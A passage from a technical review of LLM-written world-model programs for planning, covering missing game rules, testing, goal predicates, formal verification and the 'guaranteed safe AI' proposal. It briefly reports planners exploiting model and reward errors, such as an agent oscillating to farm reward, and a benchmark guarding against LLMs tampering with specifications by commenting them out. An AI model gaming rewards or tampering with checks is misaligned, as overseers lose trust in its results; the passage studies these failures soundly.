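| Altered version | 2 of 9 → 4 of 9 | 0.43 → 0.43 |

They suspect that the constraints keep bad predictions plausible enough for a long plan to remain useful, without correcting them. This makes sense, because a player who floats slightly above a platform after one step may no longer count as standing on it in the next. But the evidence is thin. In total, the planner succeeded in 4 of 18 tries without constraints and 9 of 18 with them. If the constraints had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favor would still occur by chance about 8% of the time, even assuming the tries were independent.

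### A tiebreak that random games rarely reach

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, by Javier Aguilar Martín, is the most detailed study of this problem in synthesized world models. It uses small games and has a single author, but it separates the harm caused by one missing rule from the harm caused by any other errors in the program.

He first looked for the problem in games for which the LLM had the full rules: a larger version of tic-tac-toe, the small chess-like game and a board game called Trike. Two LLMs wrote 30 programs, of which 23 reproduced every move of the recorded random games. All 23 were also correct or nearly correct on the positions that a planner visits, with accuracy dropping by less than one percentage point at most. For these games, testing on random play was enough to catch the bad programs.

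A rule can make the test misleading only if it matters in good play and almost never comes up in random play. Aguilar Martín tried five extra rules for Connect Four, and none met both conditions. For instance, a rule that gave the win to whoever filled the top center cell strongly affected planners' games but also decided 12% of random ones. In the chess-like game, good players survive longer. In its original form, 43% of games between planners lasted the full 100 moves, compared with 3% of random games. He therefore added the tiebreak, which applies only when a game reaches that limit.

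To measure how much the tiebreak affects play, he used two handwritten programs that differ only in this rule. The planner was MCTS with 600 simulations per move, and draws counted as half a win. When both players planned with the correct program, the first player scored 0.495 over 2,400 games. A player whose program lacked the tiebreak scored 0.404 against the correct program, also over 2,400 games. The missing rule therefore lowered the score by 0.091, with a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.117, even though the faulty program was right on at least 98% of the positions its planner visited.

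LLM-written programs had the same problem. Of the 20 programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from the rules without the tiebreak, nine passed the acceptance test, all in runs where the tiebreak had decided none of the 40 recorded games. In play, these nine scored only 0.345 on average, a drop of 0.154. All nine scored lower, so the drop wasn't the result of a few bad runs. It was larger than for the handwritten program, probably because the LLM's programs had other small flaws. All 20 programs written from the complete rules passed and scored 0.471, close to an even result.

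### How much harm to expect

The test can miss the tiebreak only if none of its games depends on it. If a random game depends on the rule with probability r, and the N games are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Aguilar Martín multiplies this by the play cost κ:

expected harm = κ · (1 − r)ᴺ.

With r = 0.0253 and N = 40, the chance of missing the rule is 0.9747⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36. The expected harm is 0.36 × 0.091 ≈ 0.033, so a designer who relied on this test would lose about three points per 100 games on average. The actual loss would be about nine points if the test missed the rule and none otherwise. It takes 180 random games to bring the chance of missing it below 1%.

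Changing the move limit makes the tiebreak more or less common in random play. The last column assumes a constant play cost of 0.091.

| Move limit | Random games decided by the tiebreak | Chance that 40 games miss it | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 0.001 |
| 80 | 5.6% | 10% | 0.009 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 0.033 |
| 120 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.058 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | 0.070 |

The first factor is assumed, and the second is proved. Raising the move limit from 30 to 60 to 100 didn't reduce the share of planners' games that reached it (18%, 24% and 28%), although the share of random games fell from 44% to 7%. The play cost was also similar at limits of 30 moves (0.112) and 100 (0.091). Good players might well reach a higher limit less often, which would reduce the play cost, but nobody measured it at 140 moves.

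The formula also assumes that the LLM learns the rule whenever it appears in the records, and that assumption turned out to be wrong.

### Showing the LLM the missing rule

Aguilar Martín tried to repair the incomplete programs by giving the LLM examples of the tiebreak. He added games between planners, collected more positions over several rounds of play, and finally supplied 54 real transitions in which the tiebreak applied. After 12 rounds of refinement on those transitions, the program's accuracy was 0.959, but it still lacked the tiebreak. When he instead stated the tiebreak in the written description, the LLM included it in the program on the first attempt.

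In another 120 runs, with up to 200 random games at the start and fresh ones in each round, no program contained the tiebreak. He then discovered that his own setup had almost never shown the LLM the evidence for it. The error messages cut off after 200 characters and left out the expected result, and the prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, which can't include the end of a 100-move game.

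He fixed the messages to show the expected result next to the program's, and ran 12 more trials. The LLM did not add the tiebreak in any of them. In nine, it corrected everything except the tiebreak records and stopped at an accuracy of about 0.999. A few trials with Qwen3-Coder-30B and Claude Sonnet ended the same way. In one, Claude examined the mismatched positions and concluded that scoring them as draws "already matched the specification."

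He describes this as translation rather than inference, meaning that the LLM turns written rules into code but doesn't work out missing ones. He limits the claim to the LLMs and conditions he tested, which matters because in WorldCoder and Schema, where the LLM gets no rulebook, it regularly infers rules from failed predictions. Here it may have treated the rulebook as complete, so the result could differ if the prompt included a warning that rules might be missing.

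### Wrong beliefs that pass every transition test

In games with hidden information, a program can predict every transition correctly and still mislead the planner. Transition records don't include what each player could see, so two programs with the same transitions but different belief functions get the same score, however many records the test uses.

Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the center cell, even after someone has played there. When the written rules mentioned the hidden cell, the LLM's program was right about transitions, observations and hidden states. When they didn't, the program still got every transition right, but it got only 2% of the observations and 18% of the sets of possible hidden states right.

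Testing the belief function separately helps, but random games can miss its errors too. Beacon is a game built to show this. Each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1, which determines the one safe move on each turn. Any other move loses at once. If both players survive eight turns each, they guess each other's type, and whoever has more correct guesses wins. A single safe move reveals a player's type, so the guess is easy. Two players moving at random reach the guessing stage with probability (1/2)¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536.

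He then wrote a belief function that is correct until the final round, where it returns the wrong type. In 2,000 random games, 8,156 checks found no error. A planner that used this function lost all 1,200 games against a planner that used the correct one, although two correct players always draw. Beacon is an artificial game and no LLM wrote the faulty function, so this result proves only that such errors are possible. Kuhn poker doesn't have this problem, because it has only 12 situations in which a player decides, and 80 random games almost certainly cover them all.

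### Testing where the planner goes

The natural remedy is to test the program on situations that the planner reaches. In Beacon, replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent planner was enough to expose the faulty function. That game reached the final round, and the test found four errors and rejected the function. In the chess-like game, programs that had passed on random games were likewise less accurate when tested on records from planners' games. The test revealed a problem there too, although the LLM couldn't fix it.

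Errors also matter in situations that the planner only simulates. Aguilar Martín proves that the loss from an error can't exceed the probability that the search uses the faulty part of the program at least once during a game. If two copies of a game use the same random numbers, but one has the correct program and the other has the faulty one, every move is the same in both until the search reaches a situation where the programs differ. If the search never reaches such a situation, both games end with the same result.

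A test on fresh games also gives an upper limit on the error rate. If a program passes N random games that nobody used to write it, and the test detects every error that occurs in them, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/N of such games would expose an error. That limit is 7.5% for N = 40, which is still three times the share of games that the tiebreak decides, and 0.15% for N = 2,000. The limit applies only to games like those in the test. If a competent planner plays half of the 2,000 games, the limit for that planner's games is 0.3%.

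Getting those games is difficult. Aguilar Martín had the planner use the true game, because a planner with a faulty program may never reach the situations where that program is wrong. An agent in an unknown environment doesn't have the true game, so it can only test the plans it makes with its own program. This is a good way to find false opportunities but a poor way to find hidden ones.

### Replanning after a surprise

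An agent can also compare each prediction with what happens and drop the plan at the first difference, as Schema does. In the corridor example, an agent whose program lacks the door check would stop after its fourth action. Once the LLM had added the check, the agent would follow a new plan from cell 3: left, pickup, right, toggle, right, right. It would reach the goal after ten actions in total instead of seven.

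Piriyakulkij and colleagues' planner does something similar on a larger scale. If the program predicts that the player can get from one situation to another but the player fails, the agent updates the program, deletes the connection between the two situations from its graph and looks for another route.

This works only if the agent survives the wrong prediction and has time to use what it learned. A robot that drives off a ledge may expose an error in its program, but it can't try again. In the chess-like game, the agent can't observe a wrong prediction about the tiebreak until the game is over. The observed result could help in the next game, provided the LLM accepts it as correct.

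### Comparing several programs

An agent with several candidate programs can look for a plan that works in all of them. Suppose two candidates for the corridor fit the records, but only one has the door check. Going right five times reaches the goal only in the candidate without the check, while the seven-action plan reaches it in both. A planner that requires a plan to work in both candidates picks the correct one without any new observation. Dainese and colleagues suggest combining programs that complement each other on rare but important cases.

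Requiring full agreement can make an agent too cautious, because a single candidate in which the door never opens would rule out every plan. The programs may also share an error. All nine that passed the test in the tiebreak experiment lacked the rule, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed the omission.

A more active approach is to search for a situation where two programs disagree, or where a program disagrees with the true game. In Beacon, a search that always explored the deepest position first found the faulty belief after 17 positions and 34 checks. Beacon makes this easy because every unsafe move ends the game, leaving only one path to follow. In most games, the number of positions grows exponentially with depth. A search that finds no disagreement proves there is none only if it has covered every reachable position, as the exhaustive check of tic-tac-toe did. An agent without access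 to the true game's rules can only compare its candidate programs with each other, then test in the game which one is right.

### Plans as adversarial examples for neural models

Planners can also exploit errors in neural world models. An optimizer can change an image until a classifier is almost certain it shows a cat, although no person would see one. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows that planners find similar false solutions in latent world models such as DINO-WM and LeWM.

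On Wall, a task in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, the CEM planner ran with DINO-WM for 30 rounds, and its current plan was executed after each one. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. After 60 rounds, it was 28%. The model predicted throughout that the plans were getting better. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. Across 13 combinations of model, task and planner, this share was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

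The models' own predictions barely help identify the bad plans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall, and no measure based on the predictions scored above 0.63 on either task. Tian and colleagues instead trained a small network to infer the planned actions from the predicted states, and penalized plans whose actions didn't match. For example, a plan gets a worse score if the model predicts that the agent crosses the room but the planned actions don't match that movement. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, and added at most 3.1% to the planning time.

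Errors are usually easier to locate in code than in a neural network. In the corridor, the first failed prediction points to one condition. The LLM can change that condition, then replaying the old records shows whether the change broke anything else. A network has no separate condition for the door, so developers have to retrain it or add a correction from outside. On Wall, many of the bad plans exploited position labels in the training data that didn't match the images. Fine-tuning the model on corrected labels raised success to 82%, but someone had to find the fault in the data first.

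This advantage depends on having a failed prediction to work from. A missing rule leaves no line that looks wrong, so the program seems correct until the tiebreak comes up. A failed prediction doesn't guarantee a repair, either. The LLM did not add the tiebreak even when it was given the exact records that required it, although one addition to the written rules fixed the problem at once.

The effect of errors also depends on how they are distributed. A game program is typically exact in most situations and completely wrong in a few, so a longer search does no further harm unless it reaches one of those few. LLM-written physics for a running robot is slightly wrong almost everywhere. As with a neural model, a planner can then choose actions whose many small errors add up to make the plan look better than it is, and no single line of code causes the problem.

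## Stating and checking goals as conditions on the program's state

A plan can fail to give people what they want if the reward program describes the wrong goal, even when the transition function is perfect. In a synthesized world model, the goal is code too, so people can read it, run it on any state, and search for a plan that satisfies it.

### From a sentence to a reward program

In WorldCoder, Tang and colleagues define the reward program as a function that takes an English goal c, such as "open the door", and returns another function,

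R̂(c)(s, a, s′) = (r, d),

which takes a transition and returns the reward r and a done flag d. The flag is 1 if the transition achieves the goal, and the episode then ends. For the corridor with the key and the door, the code could look like this:

```python
def reward_for(goal):
    def reward(state, action, next_state):
        cell, has_key, door_open = next_state
        if goal == "get to the last cell":
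            done = cell == 5
        elif goal == "open the door":
            done = door_open
        return (1 if done else 0), done
    return reward
```

For a new goal, such as "fetch the key", the LLM only has to add a case here.

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, nobody states the goal, so the agent has to guess it. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, represent the current guess as a goal predicate Ĝ, a condition that is either true (1) or false (0). The reward program is then

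R̂(s, a, s′) = r⁰ + (r⁺ − r⁰) · Ĝ(s, a, s′),

where r⁰ is the reward for an ordinary step and r⁺ the reward for completing a level. If these are 0 and 1, the reward is simply Ĝ. In the game where clicks change the colors of squares, nearby goal squares show which color each answer square should have, and the predicate is

Ĝ(s′) = 1 if color(q; s′) = required_color(q; s′) for every answer square q, and 0 otherwise.

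After OPINE-World receives a reward or its English notes change, an LLM turns the notes about the goal into true-or-false conditions on the objects in the current level.

Replaying the records tests the predicate along with the other rules. The predicate must be true at every step that earned the completion reward and false at all others. Until a step earns that reward, though, any predicate that is false at every recorded step passes the test, even one that can never become true.

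### Preferring programs that make the goal reachable

WorldCoder's requirement that the program make the goal reachable, known as the optimism constraint, rules out such goals. For an episode that starts in state s₀, it says that

there are actions a₁, …, aₗ and states s₁, …, sₗ with T̂(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) = sᵢ for every i, and R̂(c)(sₗ₋₁, aₗ, sₗ) = (r, 1) for some r > 0.

WorldCoder first looks for a program that fits the records, then for one that also satisfies this constraint. Requiring both from the start took slightly more LLM calls in pilot experiments.

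Suppose the goal in the corridor is "open the door", and the agent has walked around but never picked up the key. Its program has no rule for opening doors, so no plan makes `door_open` true and the constraint fails. The LLM can fix this by guessing a new transition rule, such as toggling opens the door, or a new reward, such as one for touching the key in cell 2. If it guesses the reward, the agent walks to cell 2 and gets no reward. The new record contradicts the guess, but the agent is now next to the key it needs.

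Tang and colleagues devised the example of touching the key themselves, but GPT-4 wrote a provisional goal in the run where the agent had to get a box from behind a locked door. The first reward program gave 1 point for each step closer to the box, 100 points for picking it up and −0.01 for most other moves. None of these numbers came from the records.

Anyone reading this code can see that an agent could earn points forever without picking up the box. It could step toward the box, turn around, step back and turn around again, earning 0.99 points every six actions. A planner that looked far enough ahead and didn't discount later rewards would keep putting off picking up the box. The next version dropped the points for getting closer and gave a reward of 1 only when the agent was carrying a green box, which was correct.

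The constraint speeds up learning because each plan either reaches the goal or reveals a wrong prediction. In a deterministic environment, a plan never has to visit the same state twice, so one of these happens within |S| actions, where |S| is the number of states. Each wrong prediction rules out at least one of the M candidate programs, so Tang and colleagues conclude that the agent finds the correct program within |S| × (M + 1) actions, whereas random exploration can take exponentially many. Their argument shows only that the agent reaches the goal in that time, because its program may still be wrong about states that the successful plan never visits.

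Without the constraint, WorldCoder failed to learn the environment with the box. PPO hadn't learned it after 300 million actions either.

The constraint also helps with new instructions. In one sequence of MiniGrid environments, WorldCoder first learned about keys and doors with the goal "use the key to open the door and get to the goal". It then got the goal "open the door" in an environment with no new kinds of object, and could follow this instruction without learning anything more about the environment. A version that simply prompted GPT-4 for a new reward function struggled, which surprised Tang and colleagues. They think the constraint corrects mistakes in the reward functions the LLM writes.

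One such mistake would be a reward function that checks whether the door is "unlocked" when the transition function only ever sets it to "open". No plan could earn that reward, so the search would expose the error before the agent acted. Current LLMs probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-4 did in early 2024, but the check still takes little compute.

The constraint doesn't catch goals that are too easy. A reward function that returns `(1, True)` for every transition satisfies it, and only a real step without a reward shows that the function is wrong.

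OPINE-World applies a similar condition to plans, not programs. A plan qualifies if the program predicts a positive reward at some step. If no plan qualifies, the agent can experiment on objects it doesn't yet understand, so it doesn't have to invent a goal.

### Two checks on the corridor

People can use the same kind of search to test a program. The function below finds every state the agent can reach according to the program, and each of the last two lines checks a condition on those states.

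```python
def reachable(start):
    seen, to_visit = {start}, [start]
    while to_visit:
        state = to_visit.pop()
        for action in ("left", "right", "pickup", "toggle"):
            new = transition(state, action)
            if new not in seen:
                seen.add(new)
                to_visit.append(new)
    return seen

states = reachable(START)
goal_reachable = any(cell == 5 for cell, has_key, door_open in states)
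door_respected = all(cell < 4 or door_open for cell, has_key, door_open in states)
```

The first condition is reachability, which holds if some plan gets the agent to cell 5. The second is an invariant, which must hold in every reachable state. It requires the door to be open whenever the agent is in the doorway (cell 4) or beyond it. The table shows the results for the correct program and four faulty ones from earlier sections.

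| Program | Reachable states | Cell 5 reachable | States that violate the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 14 | yes | 0 |
| No door check | 18 | yes | 4 |
| Agent with the key can walk through the shut door | 16 | yes | 2 |
| Toggling never opens the door | 8 | no | 0 |
| Pickup works in any cell, and so does toggling with the key | 14 | yes | 0 |

Without the door check, the agent can be in any of the six cells without the key, with the key and the door shut, or with the key and the door open, which makes 18 states. Four of these are violations, with the agent in cell 4 or 5 and the door shut, either with or without the key. The search can also return the shortest route to a violation, which is four moves to the right. This gives the LLM a case to correct without the agent having to act.

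The invariant catches programs that let the agent through a shut door, and the reachability check catches the program in which the door never opens. The last program is wrong on 6 of the 56 reachable state-action pairs, but it passes both checks because its reachable states are exactly the correct ones. To catch it, someone would have to write a condition on transitions, for example that `has_key` can change only when the agent is in cell 2.

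When a program violates a condition, the error may be in the condition rather than the program. If the real door could also be shut from the far side, the agent could walk through and close it behind itself. A correct program would then violate the invariant. The right condition would be that the door was open when the agent passed through, which depends on the history as well as the current state.

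### When the predicate is true but the person isn't satisfied

Suppose someone says "open the door" because they want the agent to come through it. The predicate `door_open` becomes true after five actions: right, right, pickup, right, toggle. The done flag then ends the episode with the agent still in cell 3. The transition function is correct, the goal is reachable and no state violates the invariant, but the agent hasn't come through the door as the person wanted.

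In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a missing reward would expose such a mistake, but the agent may get no such signal when a person sets the goal.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) connects this problem to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A condition that is easy to define may normally go along with what people want, but stop doing so when a strong planner optimizes for it. For example, people usually open a door to walk through it, but the planner looks for the shortest way to make the predicate true, so it doesn't walk through.

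They suggest that AI systems could help by finding cases where two possible specifications differ. In the corridor, `door_open` is true in six of the 14 reachable states and `cell == 5` in only one of those six, so the two goals differ in five states. The person can look at one of these five, such as the agent in cell 3 next to the open door, and say whether it counts as success.

This only works for differences that the state can represent. The person might also want the agent to open the door quietly or put the key back afterward, but no predicate on the corridor program's states can express either wish, because the program has no variable for noise and no action for dropping the key.

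### From enumeration to proof

The corridor has only 24 possible states, which fit on a single page, but each additional true-or-false variable can double that number. Adding 20 variables could raise it to about 25 million. At the 15,000 steps per second of Schwoebel and colleagues' programs, trying four actions in each state would then take about two hours. With 40 added variables instead of 20, it would take over 200 years.

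A bounded search checks only what can happen within a set number of steps. Any violation it finds can occur in the program, but finding none doesn't rule out violations in longer plans. In the program without the door check, the first violation takes four steps, so a search limited to three would miss it.

A proof by induction can cover any number of states by showing that the condition holds at the start and that no action leads from a state where it holds to one where it doesn't. In the correct corridor program, the agent starts in front of the door, can enter the doorway only if the door is open, and can never shut the door. These facts prove the invariant for a corridor of any length. In the program without the door check, the proof fails at the step from cell 3 to cell 4.

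Model checking means deciding automatically whether a model M satisfies a specification φ, written M ⊨ φ. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual model as a set of states with the initial ones marked, the possible transitions between states, and labels for the facts that hold in each state. For a software agent, a label might record that a user has logged in or that the agent has exceeded its budget.

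The specification can also describe whole sequences of states using temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An example is "once the agent has the key, it eventually reaches cell 5". One standard way to check such a specification is to search for an endless sequence of steps that violates it. In the corridor, the agent can pick up the key, return to cell 0 and keep trying to go left forever, so the specification fails. This check is stricter than planning because every path must succeed, not just one.

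Checking one plan takes much less work than checking every possible plan. *VeriPlan* (2025) presents a tool that translates a user's rules into temporal logic and an LLM's plan into the input language of PRISM, a model checker. The tool then shows the user and the LLM which rules the plan breaks, and the LLM can revise it.

### Probability bounds

If the environment involves chance, a useful specification sets a limit on a probability. Let pₙ(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s within n actions. It is 1 if s is a goal state and p₀(s) is 0 otherwise. For other states and n ≥ 1,

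pₙ(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · pₙ₋₁(s′).

Suppose toggling opens the corridor door only 80% of the time. The agent can then reach cell 5 within seven actions with probability 0.8. An eighth action allows a second toggle if the first fails, which raises the probability to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and a ninth allows a third, which raises it to 0.992. The requirement "at least 95% within eight actions" therefore holds. If the true rate is 70%, the probability within eight actions is only 0.91 and the requirement fails. The computation is exact, but the result depends on the estimated success rate, which may come from only a few records.

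The maximum is the best that any agent could achieve. To check a particular agent, a model checker uses the action that agent would choose in each state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for LLMs that choose each action from the current state alone. Its tool builds only the states that the LLM's choices can lead to, then passes them to Storm, another model checker.

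*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives an example with 6,880 states, in which a vehicle has to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger when its fuel is below 4. An LLM writes the weights of a small neural network that drives the vehicle, and Storm computes the probability of success, which is 1 for the best possible policy. If the probability is too low, the LLM has to work out from the model's code which states cause the problem.

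These methods check how an agent acts in a model, but they don't test whether the model describes the environment correctly.

### Limits for arbitrary Python

Enumeration runs the transition function, so the style of the code doesn't matter. The function only has to finish, return the same result for the same input and keep all its information in the state. A proof tool has to work from the code's meaning, which is much harder. No tool can decide for every Python program whether it stops. In practice, ordinary Python lacks declared types and calls libraries that the proof tool may have no description of.

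*TrustedCode* (2026) tests one way around this. An LLM adds types to AI-generated Python and translates it into WhyML, the language of the Why3 verification system. If Why3 reports errors, the LLM can try to fix them. But the finished proof applies to the WhyML version, so if the LLM changed a rule while translating it, the proof doesn't cover the Python program that the planner runs.

The LLM can also write the code and the proof together. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) has LLMs do this for a fixed specification and has to prevent them from tampering with it. The researchers anticipated, for example, that an LLM could open a comment in one block of code and close it in a later one, so that the verifier would ignore the specification in between.

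A restricted language makes proofs easier. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) uses planning domains written in PDDL, a language that describes each action by its preconditions and effects. The LLM writes one plan for a whole domain and proves in Lean, a proof assistant, that the plan always works. The LLM gets the domain's formal rules in its prompt, so it doesn't have to discover them.

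Researchers have only begun to apply such methods to world models that LLMs write. Schwoebel and colleagues' acceptance test checks invariants only on a fixed set of test cases, so they call an accepted program consistent with its invariants rather than correct. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* goes further by checking tic-tac-toe exhaustively, but that check required the true game for comparison.

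*MANTRA* (2026), which tests whether software agents follow a company's written procedures, comes closer to formal verification. It separately generates a list of checks and a world model from the same passage of those procedures. The world model defines which sequences of actions comply. *MANTRA* then validates the checks against the model with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. This can reveal conflicts between the two interpretations, but not a misreading they share.

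*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) states this limit explicitly. It checks that the probabilities in each generated model add up to 1 and examines which states the model can reach. But people also have to judge whether the model describes the situation correctly, because its structure can look normal or unusual whether or not the model is right. None of this work seems to prove that a Python world model learned from observations matches its environment, and observations alone couldn't support such a proof.

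### Certifying an agent against a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues want to use this kind of verification to make powerful AI systems safe. Their "guaranteed safe" systems have three parts besides the AI itself. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. In the corridor example, these would be the transition function, the condition on the door and the search through all reachable states.

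The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The world model should cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, err on the side of caution. The AI can remain a black box. The paper argues that testing alone can't provide this guarantee, because testers may miss a serious failure and conditions may change after the test. For example, a million safe miles by a self-driving car are weaker evidence of safety if human drivers later become more aggressive around such cars.

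They rank possible world models from Level 0, with no explicit model, through Level 1, a black-box simulator, to Level 5, where the guarantee holds in all possible worlds. They call programs written by LLMs a promising option, citing WorldCoder as an example, and place the approach at Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit the programs. They expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

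The verifier has its own scale from 0 to 10. Ordinary tests are near the bottom, and strong guarantees start at Level 8, where the verifier can report how much of the state space it hasn't covered. Level 9 requires a proof that a failure can't happen in the model, and Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read. The corridor search would reach Level 9, but only because the corridor has so few states.

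ARIA (2025), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, set out to build such a system with £59 million. Its planned "gatekeeper" would use a formal world model and safety specifications to identify and reduce the risks from other AI agents. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on applications, one of which uses PRISM to analyze automated business processes.

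According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program has since shifted its efforts from Technical Area 2, originally the machine-learning part, toward the mathematical tools. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's revised thesis also lists the control of physical systems and support for scientific modeling as possible uses. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still supports the broader idea, arguing that agents should learn predictive models that can be formally analyzed, but it presents this as a vision, not a finished system.

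### The gap between the model and the world

The main objection is that a proof covers only the model. Using the corridor program without the door check, a verifier can prove that always going right takes the agent to cell 5, even though the real door stops the agent. Critics add that the real world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to satisfy the specification in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001.

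A valid ε is hard to find because it must be the error rate on the steps this particular agent takes, which tests on random actions can't measure. For example, the corridor program without the door check is wrong on 2 of 56 state-action pairs, or 3.6%. Using that average as ε gives (1 − 0.036)⁵ ≈ 83% for the agent that always goes right, but its true chance of success is zero.

A cautious model can avoid some of this problem by returning every result that seems possible. The verifier then requires the plan to work for all of them, much like a planner that compares several candidate programs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this for human behavior, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and readably. As with candidate programs, too many possibilities may leave no useful plan, and a missing one can make the guarantee wrong.

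Their second reply is that the AI systems they worry about most could carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI can predict the world that well, they argue, a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. That may be true, but the AI might hold its knowledge in billions of weights that no person or verifier can interpret. The AI also needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do.

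Finally, they point out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can inspect them and monitor them while the system runs. This is their best argument, though it supports a weaker claim than "guaranteed" suggests. In their example, a self-driving car would switch to a backup system when it leaves the conditions its model covers, but this limits the damage only if the monitor detects the change in time.

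The gap is smaller when the thing to verify is itself a program. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, reports that DeepMind's AI agents helped prove important security properties of the messaging protocol in a four-week project. When the researchers tried older versions with known flaws, the system identified the flaws and the proofs correctly failed. People still reviewed the work at key stages, and the project didn't cover the whole app. But nobody had to infer the protocol's rules from its behavior, as an agent must in an unfamiliar environment.

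## What can be learned by reading and testing the program

An invariant or a reachability check finds only the kinds of mistake someone thought to look for. Reading the program could reveal others. For example, someone who reads the corridor's transition function learns, without having to ask, that the key opens the door, that nothing shuts the door again and that the agent can't put the key down.

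The argument that people can audit such an agent goes as follows:

1. The planner predicts the results of actions only by running the program, so the program contains the beliefs that the agent acts on.
2. People can read the program.
3. People can therefore check what the agent believes about how its environment works.

Dalrymple and colleagues rely on this argument in their safety proposal when they rate LLM-written programs higher the more thoroughly people audit them. But even a readable program shows only what the agent predicts, and readers need to know something about the environment to judge whether a prediction is true. For example, someone who has played Montezuma's Revenge will recognize a rule about firing bullets as a mistake, but to someone who doesn't know the game, it would look as plausible as any other rule.

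### Beliefs held outside the code

In WorldCoder, the LLM writes the program and a conventional planner chooses actions by running it, so the first step of the argument is close to true. It is slightly less true of PoE-World. Its experts call a handwritten function, `touches`, to decide whether two objects are in contact, so a reader has to understand that function too. The agent also doesn't always act on its model's predictions. In Montezuma's Revenge, when the model predicts that the current plan no longer leads to the goal, the agent replans only 40% of the time, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues added as an optimization.

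OPINE-World deliberately keeps part of the agent's knowledge in English notes, which can hold several competing explanations, whereas the Python program has to commit to one. Until the agent has completed a level, it can't use the program to plan toward a reward, and an LLM proposes experiments based on the notes and the table of past outcomes. When a prediction fails, the agent can take up to five more moves before repairing the program.

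One of these notes is about a gate that moves when a character steps on a plate. The LLM had assumed that the gate moves once and then stays. The records from earlier levels also fitted a gate that moves back on the second step, because nobody had stepped on the plate twice without a reset in between. On level 5 the gate moved back, and the LLM changed the rule. The code needs only the new rule, so a person who wants to know how well the evidence supports it has to read the note.

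Courtis and colleagues measured how much the agent depends on such notes by running it on the first three levels of one game, five times with notes and code comments and five times without either. Without them, the agent needed 438 actions on average instead of 217, and 24 rounds of program writing instead of 14. Two bad runs account for much of the gap in actions (the medians are 289 and 227), but the LLM evidently uses information in the notes and comments that it can't easily recover from the code.

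People can also read the LLM's English notes, perhaps more easily than Python. But replaying the records tests only the program, and the notes aren't a reliable guide to what the LLM will do. In one game, the agent had to join pieces at their connectors. In a run without the table of outcomes, the LLM noted at step 928 that its way of joining them was "FALSIFIED", because a perfect fit had earned no reward. By step 972 it had joined them in much the same way again.

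In Schema, the LLM also keeps notes and helper scripts and decides whether to use the planner, so the program may reveal little about what the agent will do. In the ablation without planning tools, the program passed all 252 checks against the records at the start of one level, but the LLM worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. With the planning tools, it took 65. A person who read the program would have learned the rules the agent had discovered, but couldn't have predicted the route it worked out by hand.

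Schema computes the program's prediction before every action, including actions the LLM came up with itself. This leaves a complete record of what the program predicted, though the LLM may have expected something else.

An audit also covers only one version of the program, and these agents revise their programs often. A designer could freeze the program after the audit and let a conventional planner choose every action. The first step of the argument would then hold, but the agent could no longer correct the program when it made a wrong prediction.

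### Short programs and accurate programs

Reading works best when a belief fits on one line. In the DiG-bench game about accepted strings, Schema's final rule was

```python
s.count('a') > s.count('b')
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can see that this program rejects the empty string and "cab" but accepts "ca". The line also suggests what to test next. A different rule, that a string must have at least one a and unequal numbers of a's and b's, also fits all twelve of the agent's practice queries. The two rules disagree about "abb", which has an a but more b's than a's, and the agent had never tried a string like that. The quiz included two such strings, and the program classified both correctly.

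WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge has fewer than 100 lines. It includes code that lets the player fire bullets, and a reader who knows the game can find that code and see that it is wrong. The mistake may come from the name of the Atari controller's FIRE button, which makes the player jump in this game.

The player's flying is harder to spot because it comes from missing rules. The reader has to notice that nothing in the program keeps the player on platforms and ladders, which is still easy to check in 100 lines.

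PoE-World's program has more than 4,000 lines, but each expert in it is short and clear. For example, one gives the player a vertical velocity of −6 when the action is FIRE and the player is touching a platform. Someone who wants to know how the player jumps can ignore every expert about skulls.

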